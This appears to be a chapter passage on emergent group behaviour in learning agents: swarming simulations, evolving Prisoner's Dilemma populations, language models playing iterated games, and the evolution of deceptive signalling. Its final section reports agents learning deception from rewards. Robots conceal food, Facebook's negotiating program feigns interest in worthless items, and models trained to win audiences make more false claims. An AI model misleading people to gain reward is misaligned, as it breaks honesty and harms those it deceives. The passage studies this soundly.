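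The change in distance is modest, but prey that learned without predators did not come closer together or align at all. Prey that learned among predators kept moving in parallel after the researchers removed the predators. The predators also learned to charge into the middle of a group and then pick off isolated animals, combining two of the methods that Demšar and colleagues had programmed separately.

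Agents can also flock for reasons other than avoiding predators. In *Foraging Swarms using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Hahn, Ritz and colleagues (2020) rewarded agents for following a moving target that most of them could not see. The agents learned to form swarms and orient themselves by one another, though each pursued only its own reward.

*Boids of a Feather Flock Together* (van Haren, Hoogen and Pattavina, September 2026) added three escape rules to the three original boid rules, letting prey dodge sideways, flee directly away from the predator, or wiggle. An evolutionary program adjusted the weights of all six rules against predators that chased the nearest animal, a random one, the one furthest from the group's centre, or the centre itself.

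Nearly all the prey survived when the predator aimed for the centre, since there was usually no animal at that exact point. These prey gave high weights to all three escape tendencies and kept formation less than the others did. The predator that chased the nearest animal was the most dangerous. Fewer than half of the prey survived it at first, and that proportion rose to only about 60%. In three of the five trials, the best prey ignored this predator and flew straight ahead in their starting formation while it ate them one by one. Their even spacing prevented it from catching several at once, and time ran out before it could finish. That strategy suits a simulation with a fixed length and the same starting positions every time, so we can probably learn little about real animals from it.

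The study is also weaker evidence about self-interest than its subject suggests. All the prey in a simulation shared the same weights, and the program selected for weights that left more prey alive. An animal that survived by exposing its neighbours, as Hamilton's frogs do, could not pass on a rule of its own. The evolved behaviour is therefore good for the group, at least in that simulation, but individuals might have reason to depart from it.

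### A swarm that nobody rewarded

In *Emergent Escape-based Flocking Behavior using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Hahn, Phan and colleagues asked whether agents trained only to survive would learn to school like fish. They called their system SELFish, short for Swarm Emergent Learning Fish. An agent received a reward of 1 for every step it survived and −1,000 when the predator caught it. It received nothing for staying close to others or for swimming in the same direction.

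Ten agents and a predator moved around a square 40 units wide with joined opposite edges, so an agent leaving on the right reappeared on the left. Each agent could see the predator and its nearest neighbours, and decided only how far to turn. The predator usually moved at the same speed as the agents but sometimes sprinted. If several agents were close to it, it chased one at random for a while. Otherwise it chased the closest. Staying near others could therefore help an agent, because the predator might chase one of them instead. The researchers did not reward schooling, but they designed a predator that could make it useful.

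Only one of the ten agents learned. Each round ended when the predator caught the learner or after 10,000 steps, and the program then copied the learner's neural network to the other nine. When the predator caught one of the others, a new agent appeared at a random place to replace it.

The agents learned to form a swarm, which took shape within about 40 steps. Hahn and colleagues compared it with boids that had an extra rule for avoiding the predator. The groups were similar in number and size, but the learned swarm was less well aligned because its members tended to quiver. When the researchers fixed the predator in one place, the agents gathered as far from it as possible and circled around one another, so they were not grouping merely because they fled the same way.

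The researchers also tried a much simpler strategy, TurnAway, in which an agent turns away from the predator and flees, ignoring everyone else. To their surprise, agents that all did this lived longer than agents that swarmed. At this stage, Hahn and colleagues could only conjecture that the learner had become stuck in a Nash equilibrium, like mutual defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma. If everyone else stays in the swarm, an agent that leaves may become the easiest target, even if they would all live longer by leaving together. Agents usually became separated from the swarm shortly before the predator caught them, which fitted this explanation.

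The copying complicates the claim that the agents were self-interested. The learner was self-interested in that its reward depended only on its own survival. The other nine did not change during a round, so it had nothing to gain from making them safer. But it could not keep an advantage over them for long, because they all behaved the same way in the next round. The copying also prevented some agents from swarming while others went their own way, even if that would have suited all of them better. The experiment shows that a swarm can result when one selfish learner keeps adapting to copies of itself, but ten agents with separate networks might have learned to behave differently.

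The same reservation applies to Li and colleagues' simulated prey, which shared one network and learned from their pooled experience. The simulations by Yang and Schmickl and by Demšar and colleagues are better evidence of what self-interest produces, because each animal inherited its own rules, and a rule could spread by helping the animal that had it, even if it harmed others.

### The choice between swarming and leaving

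*Nash Equilibria in Multi-Agent Swarms* (Hahn, Phan and colleagues, 2020) tested the conjecture by letting some agents leave the swarm. Each of ten agents followed either the learned swarming behaviour or TurnAway. The researchers ran every possible split between the two and used average survival time, in steps, as the payoff. These are the results for the original area, which was 40 units wide.

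| Agents that leave | Survival of leavers | Survival of swarmers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 517 |
| 1 | 415 | 561 |
| 2 | 476 | 590 |
| 3 | 530 | 611 |
| 4 | 576 | 612 |
| 5 | 620 | 619 |
| 6 | 642 | 614 |
| 7 | 619 | 610 |
| 8 | 575 | 598 |
| 9 | 412 | 582 |
| 10 | 183 | – |

Finding an equilibrium means comparing neighbouring rows, because an agent that switches also changes the split. If all ten agents swarm, each survives for 517 steps, while an agent that leaves alone survives for only 415. No agent gains by leaving, so the complete swarm is a Nash equilibrium, as the researchers had suspected. Hahn and colleagues explain that a lone leaver moves into open space, where it is easy prey.

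A second equilibrium has seven leavers and three swarmers. A leaver that rejoined would live 614 steps instead of 619, and a swarmer that left would live 575 instead of 610. Every agent lives at least 93 steps longer here than in the complete swarm, but no agent can bring this about alone. If three agents left the complete swarm together, each would live 530 steps instead of 517. But each could then get 590 by rejoining, so the swarm would re-form. If five left together, none would gain by going back, and a sixth and then a seventh would gain by following them.

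The second equilibrium is less secure than the first. It depends on a difference of only five steps, while the penalty for leaving the complete swarm is about a hundred. Another set of runs could therefore move the second equilibrium. Both equilibria also assume that agents have only these two strategies, and a third might do better than either.

When all ten agents left, they survived for only 183 steps, about a third as long as when all ten swarmed. Average survival was longest, at about 631 steps, when six agents left and four swarmed. Hahn and colleagues point out that an experiment that copies one agent's behaviour to all the others can never reach that mixture, because either all the agents swarm or all of them leave.

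This seems to contradict the earlier finding that TurnAway was the better strategy. Hahn and colleagues attribute the difference to group size. Swarming beats TurnAway among ten agents, the number the learner trained with, whereas TurnAway won in tests with larger groups. If so, TurnAway was the worse choice in training, which would explain why the learner didn't discover it. A change in where caught agents reappeared may also have put scattered agents at a disadvantage. In 2019 a caught agent reappeared at a random place, but in the new experiment the researchers had it reappear where the agents were most crowded, to avoid disturbing the swarm.

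The size of the area changes the game. In a square 20 units wide, one equilibrium had four leavers and six swarmers. In a square 80 units wide, ten agents that all turned away clearly outlived ten that all swarmed, perhaps because they had more room to flee before the joined edges brought them back towards the predator. The swarm would be a trap there, like the Prisoner's Dilemma, only if a lone leaver also did worse than agents in a complete swarm. That was true in the 40-unit square, where scattering was no improvement, but it may not be true in a larger one, where a lone leaver also has more room to escape.

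## Cooperation in evolving populations of Prisoner's Dilemma players

Selection left Yang and Schmickl's simulated herds with less cover than they had earlier. It also leaves a population worse off when members meet in pairs, play the Prisoner's Dilemma and leave offspring in proportion to their payoffs. This game is simple enough to work through by hand, so it is easier to see what has to change before cooperation can survive.

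### Selection when players meet only once

With the usual payoffs, two cooperators get 3 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 5 while its partner gets 0. Suppose a share *x* of the population always cooperates, the rest always defect, and everyone meets at random. A cooperator's average payoff is 3*x*, and a defector's is 5*x* + (1 − *x*), or 1 + 4*x*. Defectors therefore average 1 + *x* more than cooperators, whatever the value of *x*.

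The replicator equation describes how such a population changes, provided it is large and well mixed. A strategy's share grows if its payoff is above the population's average and shrinks if it is below. For cooperators with payoff *f* in a population with average payoff *m*:

*dx*/*dt* = *x*(*f* − *m*)

With these payoffs, the right-hand side is −*x*(1 − *x*)(1 + *x*), which is negative whenever both types are present, so cooperators decline from any starting mix.

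In a version with separate generations, each strategy's new share is its old share times its payoff, divided by the average payoff. If 90% of the population cooperates at the start, cooperators make up 0.9 × 2.7 ÷ 2.89, or 84%, of the next generation.

| Generation | Cooperators | Cooperator's payoff | Defector's payoff | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 2.70 | 4.60 | 2.89 |
| 1 | 84% | 2.52 | 4.36 | 2.82 |
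| 2 | 75% | 2.26 | 4.01 | 2.69 |
| 4 | 48% | 1.44 | 2.92 | 2.21 |
| 6 | 16% | 0.48 | 1.64 | 1.45 |
| 8 | Under 1% | 0.02 | 1.03 | 1.02 |

Defectors outscore cooperators in every generation, but their payoff also falls, from 4.6 to about 1, as they run out of cooperators to exploit.

A population can also lose its cooperators without births or deaths, as when people or programs copy others who are doing better. Suppose each agent occasionally compares itself with another chosen at random, and copies the other's strategy with a probability proportional to how much better the other is doing. Cooperators and defectors meet at a rate proportional to *x*(1 − *x*), and only the cooperators switch. On average, this gives the replicator equation again, though its speed may differ.

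### Axelrod's tournaments

Cooperation has a better chance if the same two players meet repeatedly and remember what happened. To find out how to play this repeated game well, the political scientist Robert Axelrod asked game theorists to send him programs that would play it. He had each program play all the others, a copy of itself and a program that chose at random. Axelrod (1984) describes the results in *The Evolution of Cooperation*.

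The first tournament had fourteen entries and matches of 200 rounds. Anatol Rapoport of the University of Toronto won with the simplest program, tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's previous move. It averaged 504 points a match, where constant mutual cooperation would have earned each player 600 and constant mutual defection 200.

The top eight programs never defected first, except sometimes at the very end of a match, and they averaged between 472 and 504 points. The best of the other programs averaged 401. One match between tit-for-tat and a program called Joss shows how defecting first lowered scores. Joss played tit-for-tat but defected 10% of the time after its partner had cooperated. It did so in the sixth round, and the two programs then took turns retaliating. After Joss made another unprovoked defection in round 25, both programs defected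 for the rest of the match. Joss won by 241 points to 236, but both scores were about half of what the top eight programs averaged.

Tit-for-tat can never outscore its partner in a match, because it defects only after the partner has done so. It won the tournament by scoring fairly well with almost every other program. A more lenient program that retaliates only after two defections in a row would have won if anyone had entered it.

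Someone entered that program in the second tournament, which had 62 entries and no announced final round, and it came 24th. Entrants had read Axelrod's analysis of the first tournament, and some had written programs to exploit lenient opponents. One of these, Tester, defected in the first round to see how its partner reacted and, if the partner didn't retaliate, went on to defect every other round. Tester provoked too many of its other partners and came 46th, and tit-for-tat won again.

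Axelrod then treated the second tournament as the first generation of a population and calculated later generations by multiplying the number of copies of each program by its score. Harrington, the only program in the top fifteen that ever defected first, spread for about 200 generations by exploiting weaker programs. As these died out, it had fewer programs to exploit, and by the thousandth generation it was extinct. Tit-for-tat was then the most common program and still growing the fastest.

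Tit-for-tat's victory depended somewhat on chance and on the other entries. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, got the original entries running on modern computers and repeated the tournament 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat won about 63% of the repeats. Otto Borufsen's entry, a more elaborate variant of tit-for-tat that can end a run of retaliation, won 31%. When each move had a 1% chance of being switched to its opposite, tit-for-tat fell out of the top ten. Axelrod had run a similar test on the first tournament, giving players a 1% chance of misreading their partner's last move, and tit-for-tat had still won.

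Knight and colleagues also ran a tournament with 272 programs. Automated training had produced most of the leading programs, which exploited weak opponents more than Axelrod's advice would suggest. Borufsen's program came 16th, the best result for any of the original entries. Axelrod's second tournament had been unusually favorable to tit-for-tat, since many entrants knew it had won the first and designed their programs to cooperate with it.

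### How likely another round must be

Suppose everyone plays tit-for-tat, and after each round there is a probability *w* that the same two players meet again. They cooperate throughout, so each expects 3 + 3*w* + 3*w*² and so on, which adds up to 3/(1 − *w*). A newcomer who always defects gets 5 in the first round and 1 in every later one, for a total of 5 + *w*/(1 − *w*). Tit-for-tat does at least as well if

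3/(1 − *w*) ≥ 5 + *w*/(1 − *w*)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − *w* gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4*w*, so *w* must be at least 1/2.

A cleverer newcomer alternates between defecting and cooperating. It gets 5, then 0 while tit-for-tat retaliates, then 5 again, for a total of 5/(1 − *w*²). Tit-for-tat withstands this only if 3(1 + *w*) ≥ 5, so *w* must be at least 2/3. Axelrod proved that if neither of these newcomers can do better than tit-for-tat, no other strategy can. With these payoffs, cooperation is therefore stable if matches last at least three rounds on average and the players do not know which round is the last. If they knew, they would have no reason to cooperate in that round, and so no reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the first.

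Always defecting is also stable, whatever the value of *w*, because a lone cooperator among defectors only lowers its own payoff. These two equilibria are part of a much larger set. According to the folk theorem, almost any pattern of play can be an equilibrium if the players are likely enough to meet again and each gets more than it could secure on its own. Each player keeps to the pattern because the other would otherwise defect for ever.

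The pattern need not be fair. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player can secure 1 point a round by always defecting. Suppose Column cooperates in every round and Row only in every other round, so that Row averages 4 points and Column 1.5. If *w* is 0.9, this is an equilibrium, since Column would get less by deviating from this pattern. Repetition thus allows cooperation, but also exploitation and constant defection, and the theorem does not predict which will occur.

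The outcome depends partly on who meets whom. With *w* at 0.9, two constant defectors get 10 points each per match, two tit-for-tat players get 30 each, and a tit-for-tat player gets 9 against a defector. A few tit-for-tat players scattered among defectors will die out. But if they play just 5% of their matches with one another, they average slightly more than 10 points and can spread. Axelrod showed that clustering does not help defectors invade a tit-for-tat population in the same way, because a strategy that never defects first and can keep out a single newcomer can also keep out a cluster of them.

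### Errors and the cycle of cooperation

All this assumes that nobody makes mistakes. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, they take turns retaliating until another accident either restores cooperation or leads to mutual defection. Over a very long match, they spend equal time in each of the four possible outcomes and average 2.25 points a round, the same as if they had both chosen their moves by tossing coins.

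A more forgiving player avoids most of this loss. Generous tit-for-tat usually retaliates but sometimes lets a defection pass. If it forgives too often, its partner can gain by defecting. Defecting once against a cooperative partner earns 5 points instead of 3, a gain of 2. If the partner retaliates after the defector has gone back to cooperating, the defector gets 0 instead of 3. If the partner forgives with probability *g*, the expected loss is 3(1 − *g*), which is at least 2 when *g* is at most one third. Frozen Evolution, a website on evolutionary biology, gives the usual probability of forgiveness as about 30%.

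In the early 1990s the mathematician Karl Sigmund and his former student Martin Nowak simulated populations of players who made errors and reacted to their partners with various probabilities. Defection, retaliation and generosity tended to follow one another:

1. Defectors spread first, by exploiting players who cooperate too readily.
2. As these victims become scarce, defectors mostly meet one another and earn about 1 point a round. A small group of tit-for-tat players can now do better, because they cooperate among themselves and lose little to defectors.
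3. Once most of the defectors have gone, errors are the main cause of lost points. Generous tit-for-tat recovers from them sooner and replaces the stricter version.
4. Among generous players, someone who always cooperates does about as well as anyone else, since there are few defectors to punish. Such players can increase by chance. Discover magazine suggests another reason, which is that keeping track of a partner's behaviour may take effort that unconditional cooperators save.
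5. When there are enough unconditional cooperators, a defector can earn almost 5 points a round, and defection spreads again.

Each change benefits the players who make it, at least at first, but together the changes can return the population to where it began. Tit-for-tat matters most in the second step, although it does not last. As Discover reported, generous players can displace the defectors only with help from harsher players, who then disappear.

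In *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift that outperforms tit-for-tat* (1993), Nowak and Sigmund allowed a wider range of strategies and let new ones arise by mutation. Another simple rule, called win-stay, lose-shift or Pavlov, did unexpectedly well. It repeats its last move after a payoff of 5 or 3 and changes it after a payoff of 1 or 0. The table compares two pairs, each made up of players A and B, after A defects by mistake in the second round. C stands for cooperation and D for defection, with A's move first.

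| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Two tit-for-tat players** | C, C | D, C | C, D | D, C | C, D |
| **Two win-stay, lose-shift players** | C, C | D, C | D, D | C, C | C, C |

In the second pair, A gets 5 from the mistake and so defects again, while B gets 0 and switches to defection. Both then get 1, so both switch back to cooperation by the fourth round.

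Win-stay, lose-shift also blocks the fourth step of the cycle. If it defects by accident against an unconditional cooperator, it gets 5 points and keeps defecting, so unconditional cooperators cannot build up and attract defectors. But it cooperates every other round with a constant defector, which therefore averages 3 points a round, as much as two cooperating win-stay, lose-shift players earn. With these payoffs, the strategy can only just keep defectors out. It does better if it sometimes continues to defect after mutual defection. It is also bad at invading a population of defectors, so it too needs something like tit-for-tat to invade first.

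### Clusters of cooperators on a grid

Players with no memory can sometimes keep cooperation going if they interact only with their neighbours. In 1992 Nowak and the ecologist Robert May put players on a square grid. Each player always cooperated or always defected, and in each generation it played its eight neighbours and itself. Against a cooperator, a cooperator scored 1 and a defector scored a larger amount *b*. Against a defector, both scored nothing. Each square then went to the highest scorer among its owner and the owner's neighbours.

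Suppose *b* is 1.9. On a straight border between a block of cooperators and a block of defectors, each border cooperator scores 6, because it plays five neighbouring cooperators and itself. Each border defector touches three cooperators and scores 5.7, so the cooperators advance. But a defector at the corner of a block of defectors touches five cooperators and scores 9.5, more than the 9 scored by a cooperator surrounded by other cooperators, so defectors advance at the corners. EvoLudo's *Evolutionary kaleidoscopes*, an online demonstration of the model, shows clusters of cooperators growing along straight edges and shrinking at corners and along ragged edges.

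If *b* is between 1.8 and 2, cooperators and defectors both survive. Clusters keep forming, growing and breaking up, and in Nowak and May's simulations the share of cooperators settled at about 32% whatever the starting pattern. Defectors would have taken over completely if the players had met at random.

Huberman and Glance objected in *Evolutionary Games and Computer Simulations* (1993) that every player on this grid updates at the same instant, while real animals and people do not all act in sync. They repeated one of the simulations, which started with a single defector in the middle of a 99-by-99 grid of cooperators, but updated at most one player at a time. Within about a hundred generations, everyone was defecting.

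The players' scores suggest why timing matters so much. When a whole row of border defectors switches to cooperation together, the border stays straight. If only one switches, the defectors on either side of it touch four cooperators and score 7.6. The best-scoring cooperator next to the new cooperator scores only 7, so the new cooperator goes back to defecting at its next update. Defectors at corners don't need to switch together.

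In 1994, Nowak, May and Sebastian Bonhoeffer replied that the objection held only for some payoffs. When the temptation to defect is lower, cooperators and defectors can coexist even if players update one at a time. This fits the example above, where the lone convert has no higher-scoring defector beside it when *b* is below 1.75.

Huberman and Glance had also found that when players updated separately but used out-of-date scores, cooperation increased with the length of the delay. In *Prisoner's Dilemma with Semi-synchronous Updates*, Saif and Gade (2009) studied populations in which only some players update together, and found an abrupt transition between universal defection and a mixed population. Clusters can therefore protect cooperators, but the 32% figure comes from one particular set of payoffs and one way of timing updates.

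### Language models as players

Language models' training data includes writing about tit-for-tat, so their play in these games may reflect the literature as well as the payoffs. Early studies mostly asked a model for one move at a time, and some found that models made systematic mistakes. The wording of the prompt can also bias the result. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025), which entered models in a tournament with Axelrod's payoffs, gives the example of a prompt that calls defection a great strategy.

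*Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025) put language models into an evolving population with tit-for-tat and other classic strategies. Each tournament had five phases, and after each phase the higher-scoring strategies gained copies while the others lost them. Each model's prompt included the payoffs, the chance that the match would end after each round, and the goal of maximising its total score. The table shows how often two of the models, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, cooperated.

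| Chance of ending each round | Value of *w* | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.90 | 85% | 88% |
| 25% | 0.75 | 77% | 87% |
| 75% | 0.25 | 2% | 96% |

Tit-for-tat is stable in the top two rows, where *w* is above 2/3, and both models mostly cooperated. In the bottom row, *w* is far too low for tit-for-tat to be stable. Gemini almost stopped cooperating, while GPT-4o mini cooperated more than ever and was extinct by the third phase. The final population of 24 was 16 copies of Gemini and 8 of a version of tit-for-tat that starts by defecting. GPT-4o mini had averaged 2.17 points a move over the tournament and Gemini 2.21, so a model can score almost as well as its rival on average and still die out. However, chance may have affected which strategies survived, because Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once and the early phases had just two copies of each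 strategy.

Another approach is to have a language model write a complete strategy in advance. In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (2025), Willis and colleagues asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies, turned these into programs and let them compete in an evolving population. Aggressive strategies took over less often than expected by chance.

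In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) repeated the experiment with four newer models. Each population had twelve agents. At each step, a copy of one agent replaced another agent, and agents with higher payoffs were more likely to be copied. This continued until all twelve had the same attitude. In the refined versions, the model had first criticised and rewritten its own strategies. The table gives the percentage of 500 runs that ended with only aggressive agents.

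| Model and version | Equal start | Equal start, with errors | Aggressive majority | Aggressive majority, with errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Chance alone** | 33 | 33 | 67 | 67 |
| **Claude Sonnet 4.6, original** | 2 | 24 | 12 | 60 |
| **Claude Sonnet 4.6, refined** | 23 | 29 | 59 | 62 |
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash, original** | 2 | 20 | 24 | 61 |
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash, refined** | 21 | 36 | 56 | 73 |
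| **Gemini 3.1 Pro, original** | 14 | 31 | 36 | 63 |
| **Gemini 3.1 Pro, refined** | 27 | 32 | 62 | 66 |
| **GPT-5.4 Mini, original** | 2 | 14 | 22 | 52 |
| **GPT-5.4 Mini, refined** | 4 | 25 | 28 | 60 |

Without errors, aggressive strategies did worse than chance in every case. Errors that reversed 10% of moves removed much of this disadvantage, as one would expect when cooperative strategies retaliate. Refinement also helped aggressive strategies, especially Claude's, which went from winning 12% of runs to 59% when they started in the majority. Asking for a better strategy can therefore change the outcome for a whole population, even if nobody asks for more aggression.

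Zúñiga Bolívar reports that when the types started in equal numbers and there were no errors, cooperation was the most common outcome in ten of the twelve combinations of model and prompt. That count is less informative than the percentages for aggression, because neutral strategies often cooperated almost as reliably as cooperative ones, and when two types behave alike, chance largely decides which takes over. The experiment also does not show how aggressive a model would choose to be, since the researcher assigned the attitudes. Each model turned its own strategies into code, so some of the differences between models may come from how they wrote that code.

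The companies are hard to rank by how cooperative their models are. GPT-5.4 Mini produced the most cooperative populations here, but OpenAI's model ranked behind Anthropic's and Google's in an earlier study that Zúñiga Bolívar cites, which used a different game. *Not a Monolith* (2026) reports that cooperative equilibria also differ between Chinese laboratories' models.

*Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) tested language models that interacted only with their neighbours, using the same networks as an earlier experiment with people. In that experiment, people had cooperated at similar levels on all the networks, although theory had predicted more cooperation where some players have many more connections than others. The models could reproduce the group's level of cooperation without reproducing how individual people behaved, so a realistic total is not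 enough to show that the individual agents are realistic.

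## Deception learned from simple rewards

A player in the Prisoner's Dilemma can only cooperate or defect. Many agents can also change what others believe, for example by calling, flashing a light or writing a message. If a designer rewards such agents only for results, the reward does not favour honesty for its own sake. In experiments with evolving robots, honest signals appeared when the signaller, or copies of it, shared in the benefit to others, while misleading signals appeared when the signaller competed with the robots that saw them. Researchers have since trained language models to win over an audience, and some of these models made more false claims as a result.

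### What counts as deception

Great tits sometimes give an alarm call when there is no danger, which scares other birds away from a crowded source of food. Mitri (2009) gives this as an example of animal deception in *The Evolution of Communication in Robot Societies*, though whether it qualifies depends on how deception is defined.

Intentional deception means trying to give someone a false belief. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) says that one agent deceives another about a claim if it intentionally causes the other's decision, the other wrongly believes the claim, and the deceiver does not believe it. The paper counts an agent as believing a claim if it responds to the claim and acts as though it were true. The conditions refer only to behaviour, so they can apply to a program.

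Behaviour is deceptive in the functional sense if it misleads others and exists because misleading them brought a benefit. It doesn't have to be intentional, so even a firefly can deceive. *A functional analysis of human deception* applies this definition to people, mainly because this definition explains why some misleading behaviour is not accidental even when nobody meant to mislead.

*AI Deception* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2025) adopts a functional definition for AI systems. A signal is deceptive if the receiver forms a belief from it, acts reasonably on that belief, and in doing so benefits, or could benefit, the sender. The belief must also differ from the sender's own, a condition that is hard to apply to a system too simple to have beliefs. The paper distinguishes deception from error by three signs: the false signal becomes more likely the more it benefits the sender, it recurs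 in similar situations, and it changes what the receiver does.

### Robots that could signal food

In *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots* (2007), Floreano, Mitri and colleagues put colonies of ten robots in an arena 3 metres square, with food near one corner and poison near the opposite one. Both gave off red light that the robots could see from anywhere. A robot could tell them apart only at very close range, by the colour of the paper underneath. Every twentieth of a second, a robot gained a point if it was at the food and lost one if it was at the poison.

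Each robot could also switch on a ring of blue light that the others could see. Using the light carried no penalty, but attracting other robots to the food could hurt a robot's own chances of feeding, because only eight of the ten could feed at once and they sometimes pushed one another away.

Thirty inherited numbers determined how a robot's sensors controlled its two tracks and its light. These numbers were random at first, so the earliest robots could not find the food. The robots evolved in a detailed physical simulation, with 100 colonies in each of 500 generations. Floreano and colleagues then loaded the evolved controllers into real robots, which behaved the same way.

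The researchers formed each colony from either ten identical copies of a robot or ten unrelated robots. As parents of the next generation, they selected either the 200 robots with the best individual scores or all 200 robots from the best 20 colonies. They ran each of the four combinations 20 times, then again with the blue lights disabled for comparison.

A made-up example shows why this should matter. Suppose a robot at the food switches on its light, loses 10 points to the crowding that follows, and gives each of its nine companions 5 points. The colony gains 35 points, or 3.5 per robot. Selection of whole colonies therefore favours signalling. Selection of individuals also favours it when the robots in a colony are copies of one another, because every robot signals when it finds food and benefits when the others do. But if the robots are unrelated and selection acts on individuals, the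 signaller falls 15 points behind each robot it has helped, and its genes are less likely to spread.

The results fitted this reasoning.

| Colony | Selection of | Signals that evolved | Food gathered, compared with the same robots without lights |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Identical copies** | Best colonies | Honest | More |
| **Identical copies** | Best individuals | Honest | More |
| **Unrelated robots** | Best colonies | Honest | More |
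| **Unrelated robots** | Best individuals | Misleading | Less |

When selection picked the best colonies of identical robots, two kinds of honest signal evolved. In 12 of the 20 runs, the robots lit up near the food and approached blue light, and they averaged 260 points. In the other eight they lit up near the poison, and in seven of those they also avoided blue light. These colonies averaged 197 points. Lighting up near the food probably worked better because a robot could keep signalling while it fed.

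No colony switched to the better system in the last 200 generations, though, because a change in the signal without a matching change in the response would have destroyed communication. Switching was easier where the poison signal was weak. In the two other honest conditions, robots lit up only about a fifth of the time when they detected poison, compared with 82% in the first, and four runs switched to signalling food.

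Unrelated robots under individual selection were the only ones that did worse with lights than without. In all 20 runs they tended to light up when far from the food, yet in 17 of those runs they were still attracted to blue light. Floreano and colleagues suggested that this attraction dated from an earlier stage, when blue light was a useful guide to food.

### How an accidental clue became a signal

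To test that suggestion, Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009), in *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, went back to unrelated robots under individual selection. They first made every robot switch its blue light on at random, half the time. As the robots evolved to find the food and stay there, more of the light came from around the food. The lights still came on at random, but they now gave away the food's location. After the ninth generation, robots were reliably attracted to the light.

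The researchers also measured how well blue light indicated the direction of the food. They divided a robot's view into quarters and ranked these by how much blue light each contained. They then recorded *p*, the share of the time that the food lay in the quarter of each rank. The information *I* depends on how uneven those four shares are:

*H* = −(sum of *p* log *p* over the four ranks)

*I* = (*H*ₘₐₓ − *H*) / *H*ₘₐₓ

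*H* measures uncertainty, and *H*ₘₐₓ is its value when all four shares are 25%. *I* is therefore 0 when blue light is no guide to the food's location and 1 when it is a perfect guide. If the food were in the brightest quarter 52% of the time and in each of the others 16% of the time, *I* would be about 0.12.

When Mitri and colleagues let the use of the light evolve, *I* peaked at that same value in generation 16. By then, a robot that lit up at the food was attracting rivals, so selection favoured robots that stayed dark there. *I* fell steeply over the next 30 generations. From about generation 50, robots were less likely to light up near the food than near the poison or anywhere else.

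Yet blue light always gave some information about where the food was. Early on, a robot that lit up at the food might attract several competitors, so staying dark was a clear advantage. Once most robots stayed dark there, blue light became a less reliable sign of food, and robots evolved to respond to it less. A robot that still lit up at the food then attracted fewer rivals and lost very little. Mutation kept producing such robots, and selection had become too weak to remove them all.

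The measurements weakly support this account. Selection for staying dark tended to be stronger when robots responded more to blue light, but the correlation averaged only 0.13 and was statistically significant in 11 of the 20 runs. In another test, the researchers cut the rates of mutation and genetic recombination to a hundredth of their usual values halfway through. Robots then lit up near the food 8% of the time instead of 12%. But they had also become better at finding the food, and with more of them gathered there, their light revealed the food's location as much as before.

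The populations ended up very mixed. In the last ten generations, 61.5% of robots never lit up near the food, while 11.2% did so more than half the time. Their responses to blue light also varied. About a third avoided it, and slightly more than a third were over twice as attracted to it as the average robot.

Floreano and colleagues called the behaviour of these robots deceptive, but "concealment" describes much of it better. A robot that stays dark at the food withholds a clue. Lighting up elsewhere is closer to a false signal, because it can draw a rival the wrong way. In her thesis, Mitri reserves "deceptive" for signals that leave receivers worse off than if they had not perceived them. It is unclear whether the robots' signals meet that test. The robots gathered less food with lights than without, but in the 2009 experiment blue light remained a slightly useful guide on average. Searcy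 and Nowicki (2019), in *Signal reliability and intraspecific deception*, expect animal signals to be useful on average in the long run too, because receivers would otherwise stop responding.

Any deception in the two experiments was functional. Robots that kept rivals away from the food left more offspring, but neither experiment is evidence that they intended to mislead. About thirty numbers connected a robot's sensors directly to its tracks and light, and nothing in that arrangement could represent what another robot believed.

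### Negotiators that feigned interest

Learning from reward can favour a misleading message, much as selection favoured a dark robot. An early example came from Facebook in *Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017), which used neural networks that were tiny by today's standards. Two negotiators exchanged messages in English to divide a set of five to seven books, hats and balls. Each knew only what the items were worth to itself. The whole set was worth 10 points to each negotiator, and both got nothing if they failed to agree.

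The networks first learned to imitate people from 5,808 human dialogues, but they compromised too readily. The researchers then had a network practise against a fixed copy of the imitator, rewarding the network for its own score. The strongest version also planned ahead. Before each message, it drafted ten candidates, simulated five ways the conversation might continue after each, and sent the candidate with the best expected score.

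In one conversation, this program valued two hats at 5 points each and four books and a ball at nothing. It first asked for everything except the ball. When its human partner refused, it gave up the books, kept the hats and scored 10 out of 10, while the partner got 6. The partner wasn't entirely candid either, and wrote that the ball would bring in nothing when it was worth 2 points. Lewis and colleagues report many cases where a program feigned interest in a worthless item and later conceded it, but they do not count them. Some of these opening demands may have been just a habit of asking for too much.

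Harder bargaining did not raise the planning program's score against people, because only 57% of its negotiations ended in a deal, compared with 77% of the imitator's. The planning program averaged 4.6 points to its partners' 4.2, whereas the imitator had averaged 4.7 to its partners' 5.8. The two sides' combined score therefore fell from 10.5 to 8.8.

Nobody programmed the bluff, so it is deceptive in the functional sense if the programs came to use it because it won points. There is also some case for calling it intentional, because the program chose its messages by simulating the replies and would have chosen differently if those had been different. But it simulated only words and scores, and the researchers did not test whether it represented what its partner thought the program wanted.

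### Language models that compete for an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) asked what happens when language models learn to please customers, voters or social media users. The title alludes to Scott Alexander's essay *Meditations on Moloch*. They trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. They instructed the models to remain truthful.

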